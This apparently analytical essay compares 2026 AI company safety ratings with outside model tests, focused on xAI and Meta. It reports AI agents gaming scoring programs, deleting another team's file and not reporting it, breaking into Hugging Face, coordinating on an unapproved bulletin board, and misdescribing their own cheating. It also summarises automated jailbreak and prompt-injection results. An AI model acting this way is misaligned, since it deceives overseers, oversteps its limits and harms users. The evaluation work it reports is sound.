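But it did not assign Grok 4.1 a risk level. Meta rated Muse Spark both with and without safeguards, so readers can question each rating. For Grok 4.1 they have only the scores and can't tell which result, if any, would have stopped the release.

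This matters because of the deception results. Grok 4 had scored only seven points below xAI's limit on MASK, which left little room for the increase in deception that xAI reported. A developer with a working decision process would explain why it considered a more deceptive model acceptable.

The other major gap is in testing for AI research and development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all test whether their models could do or speed up the work of building better AI. These tests help assess the risk of losing control of AI. Musk has warned about that risk for longer than almost anyone else in the industry, but xAI reported no such tests. Neither did the Chinese companies or Mistral.

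Some of the criticisms apply to all nine companies. None ran a trial with human participants to see whether its graded model would help them cause harm, and almost none got an independent review of its safety tests.

### Why the reviewers gave xAI an F

xAI scored 0.65 in July 2026, down from 1.17, and came seventh of nine. Its grades fell in four domains and stayed at F in the other two.

| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 | What the institute or its reviewers found |
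|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D- | "Gaping holes", including no data on AI research and development, and weak efforts to bring out the model's full abilities |
| Current harms | F | F | Mass generation of child sexual abuse material, and use of Grok to "nudify" people, including minors |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D | Some useful thresholds, but nobody with defined authority to act on them |
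| Existential safety | F | F | Little evidence of engagement and no credible strategy |
| Governance and accountability | D | F | No published whistleblowing policy |
| Information sharing | C | D | Some system prompts published, but no description of intended behaviour and little said on policy |

The image scandal explains less than a quarter of the 0.52-point drop in xAI's overall score. xAI already had an F for current harms in December, so even a fall from the highest possible F to zero in that category would have lowered its overall score by less than 0.12 points.

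Information sharing and governance probably lowered xAI's score more. The fall from C to D in information sharing lowered it by 0.12 to 0.22 points, and the fall from D to F in governance by 0.05 to 0.22. Reviewers contrasted Musk's public warnings and support for SB 1047 with the company's silence on most policy questions. His support for the bill had helped keep xAI ahead of Meta in earlier editions, but by 2026 it was two years old and the company had added little to it.

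The scandal may still have kept xAI from getting a D-. xAI missed that grade by 0.05 points, and a score 0.3 higher in current harms would have been enough to reach it. xAI would still have ranked behind Alibaba Cloud, which scored 0.87.

Reviewers gave xAI a D for its framework, only one step above the D- they gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no framework. The D follows from their view that xAI's thresholds don't bind anyone, though it seems harsh on a company that has published thresholds and threat models. The reviewers were arguably too generous to Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which they credited for having dedicated safety teams and for signing general commitments, one of which a reviewer dismissed as "generic".

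Kim's lawsuit could not have been part of the evidence for the F in governance, because the institute stopped gathering evidence on 3 June, six days before he sued. The state suits came months after the grades. If a court finds that xAI fired Kim for raising safety concerns, the next reviewers will have a documented case of retaliation, whereas these reviewers mostly lacked information.

### What counts in xAI's favour

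xAI publishes some of the system prompts that it gives Grok. Of the nine companies, only Anthropic also does so, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI publishes a description of how its models should behave but not its prompts, and Meta had published neither. The disclosure has had real value. Users found errors in Grok's instructions during 2025 because they could read them, although the published version turned out to be incomplete.

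Virginia is using xAI's published instructions about "teenage" and "girl" as evidence in its lawsuit against the company, so this openness increased xAI's legal risk. A competitor that kept equally bad instructions private would have been harder to sue. That is a good reason for raters to keep rewarding disclosure, since companies otherwise have a legal incentive to stop. But the credit should be for letting outsiders see the instructions, not for their quality. xAI's own staff could have read those lines before release and asked how they would work with a photo-editing tool.

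In May 2026 xAI, Microsoft and Google also agreed to give the US government early access to their AI models, according to a headline carried by Claims Journal. This could partly make up for what xAI doesn't disclose, because government testers can examine a model before release and may know more than outside academics about weapons and cyberattacks. How much it helps depends on how long the testers have, whether they can test with the safeguards removed, and what happens if they find something dangerous, including whether anyone at xAI has the authority to act on it.

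## How Grok and Meta's models fared when outsiders tested them, 2026

The AI Safety Index depends heavily on disclosure, so its reviewers could have graded xAI too low in July 2026. Testers who work directly with the models avoid this problem by sending the same requests to every company's model and counting the results. A company's written framework and its owner's comments don't affect the count. If xAI were careful but secretive, Grok should do about as well as competing models on these tests.

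Three outside organisations published comparisons of AI models in the second half of 2026. Grok came last of four models in one and second to last of 20 in another. The third gave no clear result for Grok.

### The price of getting past the safeguards

On 29 July FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, began ranking models by how well they resist attempts to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains the method. Staff built software that generates jailbreak attempts automatically, then sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models under identical conditions. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. They then estimated how much an attacker with the same software would have to spend to find one.

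FAR.AI spent $58 to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works in every area, for Grok 4.5. A jailbreak for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by the same method would cost more than $14,000.

These prices depend on what each model costs to use as well as on its safeguards. If one attempt costs c dollars and a share p of the attacks works, an attacker who picks attacks at random will spend about c/p dollars before one succeeds, so a cheap model will look weaker than an equally well-protected expensive one. But differences in usage cost are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 240 to one, and they cannot explain why hundreds of attacks worked on the two weaker models and none on the other two.

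The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, based on an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, puts the number of attacks at roughly 1,500. If one in 500 of the attacks the software can generate were a universal jailbreak, the chance that 1,500 random ones would all fail is only about 5%. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore probably very resistant to this kind of attack, though not to every kind. Gleave says the test is deliberately not the hardest possible, and FAR.AI found that an expert who learns from each attempt could discover about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models.

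Failing the test is more informative than passing it. FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found is of a known type with an existing defence, and that other companies already use those defences in their products, so xAI and Google could have used them too.

The harm added by Grok's weak safeguards is hard to estimate. FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will try another, so everyone's security depends on the least protected frontier model available. But all four models it tested were closed, and an attacker can cheaply remove the refusals from an open model. Grok's safeguards therefore matter most for tasks that Grok can do but open models cannot.

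Other testers have found similar weaknesses. *Capability is closing the open-closed gap* (2026), by the security company F5, reports that Grok 4.5 entered F5's leaderboard at the bottom in August, while Claude Fable 5 entered at the top. Cisco's earlier *Proprietary Problems* compared 15 models, including Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro. For both, the share of successful attacks rose by more than 54 percentage points when the tester could keep trying.

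Cisco also found that persistent attackers' success rate was about 45 percentage points lower when Grok 4.1 Fast was set to reason before answering. A single score for "Grok" may therefore not describe the version a customer uses, and xAI had a much safer configuration of the same model available.

### Agents that cheat

On 1 December, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, whose questions the company keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. One benchmark measures how often an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work.

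Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan gives each model 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, more than any other model except Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%. Four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8%.

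These rates are uncertain because there were so few scenarios. Gray Swan gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%. Grok's uncertainty could be larger. In the most uneven case, where it cheated every time in half of the scenarios and never in the others, its true rate across similar tasks could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Even the low end is far above the leading models' rates, but the 12-point difference between Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash may be due to chance.

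Cheating matters for loss of control because an agent that cheats pursues a score instead of what its user wants. Faisal cites research Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Gray Swan's result is also consistent with xAI's own earlier tests, in which Grok 4.1 was more deceptive than its predecessor.

A good test result is weaker evidence of safety than a bad result is of trouble. OpenAI now leads Gray Swan's ranking, but in July its agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Faisal reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. Those agents predate GPT-6.2 Astra.

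The British government's AI Security Institute also tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks with clear rules, and all five tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute reports that when models that had tried to cheat were asked about it, they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Its tasks differed from Gray Swan's, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But models from the two highest-graded companies cheat too, so Grok's problem is one of degree.

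### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

A model that refused every request would pass a test of safeguards but be useless. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, tried to account for this in an index it launched on 1 December. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals hold up under common attacks. Each model gets one score for refusing harmful requests and another for answering harmless requests on the same subjects. The final score is an average of the two, with more weight on refusals.

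This is a fair way to test a developer like xAI, which wants its chatbot to be less restrained than others, because a model earns credit for answering questions that an overcautious competitor would refuse. Artificial Analysis also limited the first version to harms that almost everyone condemns. It left out bias, manipulation and ideology, where people disagree about the right answer, so Grok's politics shouldn't affect its score.

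Artificial Analysis keeps current scores on a live leaderboard. Its index does not yet cover sexual images made without consent, the failure for which Grok became notorious in January, but the firm plans to add them in a later version. The firm tests closed models through the developer's own service but runs open ones itself, without the separate filters that a company might add, so Meta's Muse Spark Open would face a harder test than Meta's closed models. This is realistic, because a malicious user would also leave the filters out.

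### The missing results for Meta

These tests provide much less evidence about Meta's grade. None of the four models in FAR.AI's first ranking was Meta's. Press reports by Faisal and InternetUA on Gray Swan's cheating test don't mention a Muse model either. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) is a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage.

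Most of the detailed evidence about how Muse behaves still comes from Meta, apart from Apollo Research's examination of the first Muse Spark. Meta's fourth place in the AI Safety Index could be right, but no outside comparison has confirmed it, whereas FAR.AI and Gray Swan have confirmed the doubts about xAI.

### Who pays the testers

FAR.AI describes itself as independent, but did not name its funders when it launched the leaderboard. According to Faisal and InternetUA, Gray Swan funds its own public tests under a written conflict-of-interest policy and keeps editorial control over the results. It also sells private tests to AI developers and is creating 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, which makes AI chips and models. Gray Swan ran a public contest with the UK's AI Security Institute in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models (Gray Swan, 2025).

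Gray Swan also has a connection to OpenAI, whose models took the top four places in the cheating test. Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. There is no sign that this affected the results, and Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment, so others can examine them. But the connection is a good reason for another group to repeat the test.

Artificial Analysis developed the list of risks behind its index with Nvidia and Microsoft. More than 20 other organisations supported the work, including Gray Swan and Scale AI, in which Meta agreed to buy a 49% stake in 2025. The list of partners does not include xAI or any of the three companies that score highest on the AI Safety Index.

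Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that much of the field is less independent than it appears. Many testing organisations share board members and advisers, employ people who used to work for AI companies, and grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose donors have spent heavily on preventing AI catastrophes. This shared funding could well influence which dangers testers study, but it is less likely to explain why Grok failed a test that Claude passed, since both faced the same attacks. Google's poor results also count against the idea that testers protect rich and well-connected companies.

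### How the tests compare with the AI Safety Index

| Company | Index rank, July 2026 | Cost of a universal jailbreak (FAR.AI) | Runs in which agents cheated (Gray Swan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st | None found; over $14,000 (Claude Fable 5) | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2), 14.1% (Claude Opus 5) |
| OpenAI | 2nd | None found; over $14,000 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
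| Google | 3rd | Under $300 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | 7th | $58 (Grok 4.5) | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

The results for xAI agree with its grade. The Future of Life Institute stopped gathering evidence in early June and based its risk assessment grade mainly on Grok 4.1. FAR.AI and Gray Swan used different methods to test two later xAI models and found serious weaknesses in both. If xAI had been doing good safety work in private, it should have shown up in these tests.

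Google's results are harder to reconcile with the index. FAR.AI's test ranks the four companies in the same order, but the gaps between them are very different. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost at most about five times as much to break as Grok 4.5, while the two strongest models cost at least 46 times as much as Gemini. In the index, Google's score was more than twice xAI's. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, another FAR.AI study, found that Google's models had become worse at refusing to promote extreme causes while OpenAI's and Anthropic's had improved.

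But Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted a different danger better than any other model, InternetUA reports. Attackers who hid instructions in the material an agent was reading took it over only 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Google's ranking therefore depends heavily on which of its models and which dangers the tester chooses.

The tests therefore support the index's rating of xAI much better than its ranking as a whole. Someone choosing between Claude and Grok would reach the same conclusion from the index as from the FAR.AI and Gray Swan tests, but Google's third place could badly mislead anyone who takes it to mean that Gemini has strong safeguards against misuse. Google may still deserve its rank, because most of the index covers things that can't be measured by sending prompts to a model.

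### Beyond the reach of a model test

Testers can find out what a released model does, but not who decided to release it or whether anyone could have stopped the release. They also can't see how a company protects its weights, treats employees who raise concerns, or uses stronger models internally before the public gets them. No benchmark would have revealed the badly configured test environment from which Meta's model broke into another company.

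More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations have asked AI companies to let outsiders examine such practices. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September, calls on every frontier developer to let independent evaluators work inside the company. They would assess its training, deployment, oversight and safeguards as well as its models, and investigate serious incidents. The conditions also exclude evaluators that do other significant business with frontier companies, which might rule out Gray Swan because of its private testing.

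The letter welcomes several AI companies' public support for the idea and cites a post by Musk as an example. Embedded evaluators could answer the questions about safety staff and decision-making that xAI left blank in the Future of Life Institute's survey that spring.

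## Whether the raters are biased against open or irreverent developers

Dan Hendrycks, who was then xAI's safety adviser and shares the raters' fears about AI, made one of the most detailed complaints about AI safety ratings. He was replying to *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, the 2024 post with which Zach Stein-Perlman launched the first version of AI Lab Watch. Hendrycks thought the site penalised companies for publishing model weights, although it was far from clear at the time that doing so was harmful. He called its points for having someone work on "scalable oversight", a family of methods for supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to judge, an "EA vibes check", meaning a test of whether a company fits in with effective altruists. He also complained that the site ignored dozens of Meta papers on alignment and gave too much credit for promises that companies could easily break.

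Later ratings give critics more grounds to allege bias. The raters mostly read documents, so a company whose staff write fluently about catastrophic risk may score well whatever it does in practice. The Future of Life Institute also grades companies partly on their opinions. One of its 2026 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the institute's own Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Two others cover whether a company's leaders acknowledge catastrophic risk and how the company lobbies on AI safety laws. Some criteria, such as containing a model or protecting its safeguards from fine-tuning, are also much easier to meet for a developer that keeps its weights private.

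A company that publishes its models, doubts catastrophe scenarios and builds a chatbot that refuses less could therefore lose marks on several criteria without being more dangerous than its competitors. Meta and xAI have each fitted parts of this description.

### How much Meta's place depends on the rater

SaferAI and AI Lab Watch disagree about how Meta compares with Google DeepMind. SaferAI, which scores only written promises, put Meta one point above Google DeepMind in December 2025. AI Lab Watch, which mostly scores what companies have done, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind about four times as much.

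In the category scores that Stein-Perlman published in July 2025, risk assessment accounted for 7.6 of the about 16 points between Google DeepMind and Meta. Google DeepMind scored 29% in that category and Meta scored 1%, and the category counts for 27% of the total. Support for safety research accounted for another 3.9 points. Preventing misuse and preparing for extreme security, the categories that openness affects most, together accounted for only 1.1 points. xAI and Microsoft also scored zero in both, although they kept their leading models closed.

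Meta had promised about as much as Google DeepMind but had delivered much less. Hendrycks's complaint about Meta's alignment papers could affect the research category, where Meta scored 28% and Google DeepMind 56%. But even with Google DeepMind's mark in that category, Meta's total would have risen only to about 9%.

Both companies have sometimes scored well on SaferAI's criteria. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers five companies' scores on these criteria. Meta had the highest score of the five in the institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). It also led in *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), where xAI had by far the best mark for stating how much risk it would accept. In *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), xAI scored higher than both Google DeepMind and Meta.

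| What was scored, July 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 28% | 27% | 17% | 33% | 5% |
| Analysing risks | 26% | 34% | 31% | 36% | 31% |
| Setting a risk tolerance (part of analysing risks) | 7% | 16% | 3% | 24% | 57% |
| Governance | 48% | 38% | 16% | 15% | 23% |

xAI was the only one of the five to get any credit for expressing its risk tolerance fully in numbers. It also got 75% for naming someone responsible for each major risk, against 25% for Anthropic and 10% for Meta. At the time xAI had published only a draft framework, which didn't cover any model people were using. If anything, these marks were generous.

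By December, xAI's scores had changed in line with the text of its framework. Its score for identifying risks rose from 5% to 22% after it described which steps towards a biological weapon its models should refuse to help with, and its governance score fell from 23% to 16% after it weakened several promises. But Meta's February framework scored 33% for identifying risks in July and only 23% in December, so SaferAI had probably changed its criteria or become stricter. A difference of a few points between companies therefore means little. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, after both companies had replaced the frameworks it scored in December.

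Meta and xAI scored very differently in a rating from outside the AI safety field. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures how much developers disclose about their models, including the data used to build them and how people use them. It does not grade plans for controlling superintelligence. Meta scored in the middle group, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney had the two lowest scores.

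The size of the gap between Meta and Anthropic therefore depends heavily on what a rater counts. xAI's low standing depends less on that choice, although the Future of Life Institute ranked it fourth in both 2025 editions.

### The July 2026 grades without the contested parts

Critics could object most strongly to three of the six domains in the AI Safety Index. Existential safety reflects the reviewers' view of the future, while governance and information sharing depend heavily on what a company publishes and how it behaves in politics. Anyone can drop these three domains and average the remaining letter grades using the institute's conversion to numbers.

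| Company | Published score | Average of all six letters | Only risk assessment, current harms and frameworks | All domains except current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 2.10 | 1.94 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
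| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.14 |

The order stays the same when only the three less contested domains are counted, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud tie. Existential safety barely affects the gaps between companies because the reviewers graded every company harshly on it. Without it, Meta's average rises from 1.05 to 1.26 and OpenAI's from 2.10 to 2.26.

Removing the current harms domain makes more difference, moving xAI from seventh to fifth, ahead of Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. xAI's low rank appears to depend on that domain, which covers Grok's sexual images of real people, and not on Musk's opinions or a missing policy.

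However, each letter grade covers a range of scores, and differences within that range affect this comparison. xAI's published score of 0.65 means that its six domain scores add up to about 3.9. If its F for current harms was a 0, the other five domains average 0.78. If it was just under 0.7, the top of the F range, they average only 0.64. The same calculation gives a five-domain average between 0.64 and 0.70 for Alibaba Cloud and between 0.66 and 0.72 for Z.ai. xAI is certain to rank above both companies only if its score for current harms was below about 0.3. A score that low is quite likely, given what the reviewers wrote about the images, but the published grades don't prove it.

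Meta's fourth place is more secure. Its letter grades in the three less contested domains allow an average from 1.23 to just under 1.57. The highest possible average for Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud is just under 1.23.

The letter grades also count against the idea that reviewers undervalue companies that do good work but write little, because both companies scored higher for their written frameworks than for current harms. Of the six domains, current harms is the closest to outcomes and depends least on a company's own documents, since it includes benchmark results and public incidents. Meta got a D- for current harms and a C- for its framework. xAI got an F for current harms, and its best grades were Ds for its framework and for sharing information.

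The indicators that measure opinions also have little effect on the overall score. If reviewers gave the ten information-sharing indicators equal weight, even raising Meta from zero to top marks on three of them (endorsing the statement, acknowledging catastrophic risk, and lobbying) would have added only about 0.2 points to its overall score. Meta would still have had a D+ and ranked fourth.

Z.ai provides a small test of whether agreeing with the institute raises a developer's score. Its chief executive signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it is controllable and has public support, according to the institute's own press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). In the next edition, Z.ai got a D for information sharing, the same as xAI, and an F for existential safety. Its overall score fell from 1.12 to 0.88.

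### Open weights and tone

Five of the nine companies in the 2026 index are known for publishing model weights. Meta came fourth, Z.ai fifth, Alibaba Cloud sixth, DeepSeek eighth and Mistral last. The three leaders all keep their best models closed, so openness is clearly associated with low grades.

Openness didn't necessarily cause these low scores. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have no published safety framework, and the institute's first recommendation to each was to write one. It didn't recommend in 2026 that any company stop publishing weights. Openness should lower scores most in the current harms category, which includes the indicator for protecting safeguards from fine-tuning. Yet Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a C- there, only one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above xAI, whose Grok models were closed.

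OpenAI shows that a company can publish weights and keep a good grade. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained a version of the model on dangerous material to estimate how capable an attacker could make it, and concluded that even this version stayed below the high-risk level in its framework. In December the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) still ranked OpenAI second, with a score of 2.31. The comparison with Meta is imperfect because Llama was Meta's flagship, while gpt-oss was a sideline for OpenAI and reviewers mainly assessed its closed flagship.

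In Stanford CRFM's index, the five open-weight developers scored higher on average than the eight closed ones, both overall and in every domain. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek still finished in the bottom half. Publishing weights lets outsiders study a model, but it doesn't reveal what data the company used or how it tested the model before release.

Hendrycks was nonetheless right about the first version of AI Lab Watch. Another reader checked the criteria and agreed, arguing that a company should get full credit if it assesses risks well and publishes weights only when the benefits seem to outweigh the harms. Stein-Perlman accepted that the wording was flawed and admitted that parts of the site described its criteria as requiring private weights, but doubted that a correction would change any company's score.

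Stein-Perlman later rewrote the scorecard from scratch, as *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* explains. The misuse prevention category now covers models that companies offer through their own services, and applies once those models can enable catastrophic harm. This is much fairer to a company that publishes a weak model.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had seen the same difficulty in its 2023 comparison, which gave Meta 48%. It acknowledged that the points Meta lost for security and misuse touched on an "emotive debate" about open models, so readers could see that part of the low score reflected a disputed policy choice. It also quoted the British government's view that open access to low-risk models may help people understand AI safety.

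No indicator in the AI Safety Index measures tone. The closest are the safety benchmarks, which test whether a model refuses appropriately, stays honest under pressure and behaves ethically. One of them, TrustLLM, also covers alignment with "human values and expectations". A chatbot that is rude by design or answers borderline requests could lose some points on such a test. But one set of benchmarks comes from the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, so that set is unlikely to be biased against Grok.

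The written comments on xAI are about sexual images, missing tests and the lack of anyone with authority over safety. Reviewers could also have criticised xAI's commitment to deploy military AI "without ideological constraints", but the Future of Life Institute reports that they explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case, where they criticised it.

Bias could still enter through the evidence. The institute relies on public reports of serious incidents, and journalists pay unusual attention to anything Musk owns, so a similar failure at a less famous company might never reach the reviewers. This is a reasonable concern about the incident indicator in general, but a weak defence of xAI in 2026, because Grok posted its images publicly, where outside groups could count them.

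Direct tests of the models are less favorable to open developers than the Stanford index is. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models fared worst in Gray Swan's tests. Direct tests also exposed weaknesses in Grok.

### What changed when Meta closed its best model

Meta's score rose between the last two editions of the index. In the same few months, Meta published a fuller framework, ran more tests, answered the institute's survey for the first time since the index began, and kept the weights of its new flagship model private. A critic could see the higher score as a reward for giving up openness, but the other changes could also explain it.

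Survey participation is the easiest of these changes to compare across companies. Five companies answered the survey for each of the last two editions, but not the same five.

| Company | Answered for December 2025 | Answered for July 2026 | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | No | Yes | +0.22 |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | −0.07 |
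| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | −0.11 |
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | −0.24 |
| xAI | Yes | No | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | −0.55 |

The only company whose score rose was also the only one that started answering the survey. xAI, the only company that stopped answering, had the second-largest drop. This could easily be a coincidence, since each change involved just one company. DeepSeek's score fell slightly more than xAI's although DeepSeek didn't change how it responded to the survey, so a score can fall that far even when a company hasn't stopped answering.

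The survey probably did help Meta in one domain, governance, where its grade rose to a D+. Sixteen of the survey's 35 questions are about whistleblowing. Meta has not published a full whistleblowing policy, so reviewers could judge the policy's quality only from the details Meta gave in the survey or in related documents.

Closing the weights should have helped Meta most in the current harms category, but its grade there fell. The new indicator for serious incidents may have offset some of the benefit, because it counted Meta's record with children against the company. Keeping the weights private may also have made Meta's plans for containing its models more convincing. The grades alone can't separate these effects, but they don't look like a simple reward for closing the model.

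The next edition could be a better test. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 in October 2026, four months after the institute stopped gathering evidence. If reviewers lower Meta's grades for that release, their comments should show whether they object to the openness itself or to a lack of evidence that the release was safe. The break-in by Muse Spark 1.1 will make the overall score harder to interpret.

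Openness can't explain xAI's fall, because Grok was closed in both editions. Dislike of Musk or of Grok's manner is not a good explanation either. If it had decided the grade, xAI should have failed in December, five months after Grok praised Hitler on X. Instead, the panel ranked xAI fourth, and its members were almost the same in both editions, with Robert Trager the only addition.

xAI missed a D- by 0.05 points and might have earned one by answering the survey. If the ten information-sharing indicators are weighted equally, full credit for the survey would have added about 0.07 points. Answers could also have filled gaps in other domains. But xAI would have needed at least another 0.15 points to match Alibaba Cloud.

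A company that suspects its documents make it look worse than it is has more reason to reply to a rater than one whose documents are already good. This weakens the objection, which a critic might raise, that losing points for not replying is a penalty for refusing to cooperate with a hostile rater.

### The raters' money and causes

The Future of Life Institute has financial ties to people behind two of the companies it grades. Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants in 2015. His company xAI still failed, which suggests that the money did not buy favourable treatment.

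The tie to Anthropic is more troubling. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Anthropic came first again in 2026. Tallinn does not grade the companies, and the institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. But its staff choose the reviewers, the indicators and the evidence, so the panel's independence doesn't remove the problem.

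SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and the Cambridge group also put Anthropic first, which suggests that Tallinn's investment isn't the reason for its lead. These raters aren't fully independent checks, since the safety field is small and shares many funders, as Bak-Coleman has argued. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic. Krishan (2026) notes in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that they singled it out over military work, including a reported link to an attack on a girls' school in Iran. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

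If the raters favored Anthropic, that would widen its lead over both Meta and xAI, but it would not explain why Meta rose while xAI fell.

SaferAI's help with G42's framework matters less. If SaferAI's familiarity with the text raised G42's score, Meta, which ranked fourth, may have deserved G42's third place, and xAI would have moved up at most one place.

The institute's politics matter more than its donors in deciding whether it graded Meta fairly. In February 2026 it announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. When it published the December 2025 grades, its president, Max Tegmark, complained that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants" and that they lobbied against binding standards. The institute therefore takes a side in the same policy dispute in which it grades Meta's conduct. A reader who thinks SB 1047 was a bad bill has reason to ignore the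 indicator that grades this conduct. Leaving it out would change Meta's overall score by at most about 0.07 points, assuming equal weights.

Several reviewers also have strong public views. Stuart Russell wants AI companies to prove that the yearly risk of losing control is below one in 100 million, a standard he compares to the one for nuclear reactors. David Krueger initiated a well-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. None of the seven reviewers' biographies in the 2026 report mentions defending open-weight models.

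The panelists don't all hold the same theory of AI safety. One argued that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and are "out of touch with the reality of risks", including deaths that have already happened. Another rejected interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, as a main safety strategy because detecting a problem doesn't prevent it. Anthropic is known for its interpretability research. These criticisms are evidence that the panel didn't merely reward agreement with the leading laboratories.

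### How the raters answer

SaferAI defends grading documents on the grounds that laws such as SB 53 increasingly give them force, so their exact wording matters. Stelling and colleagues publish a score, a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, so anyone at Meta or xAI who thinks a mark is unfair can find the sentence in dispute.

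Stein-Perlman makes a more modest defence, describing the scores and weights as "largely judgment calls" and endorsing the written assessments more than the numbers. That is a good reason not to argue over whether Meta deserved 5% or 9%, but it does little to help readers who see only the totals.

The Future of Life Institute's defence rests on its fixed grading standards and published evidence. Its grades are also narrower than headlines suggest. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that they don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

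The Future of Life Institute has accepted one charge of bias, which concerns Chinese companies. In its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), it conceded that it was grading them on self-governance and information sharing, which are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It also noted that companies in China relied less on voluntary policies because the country already regulated advanced AI. The institute now gives reviewers an explanation of Chinese rules for each domain, which it hopes will reduce "systematic bias in grading".

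The institute could similarly use its grading sheets to explain which safeguards are impossible once a model's weights are released, what a developer can do beforehand instead, and how much risk a model adds beyond those people can already download. It could also add a reviewer who has defended open models in print, and publish each reviewer's grades without names. Readers could then see whether one reviewer graded Meta very differently from the others.
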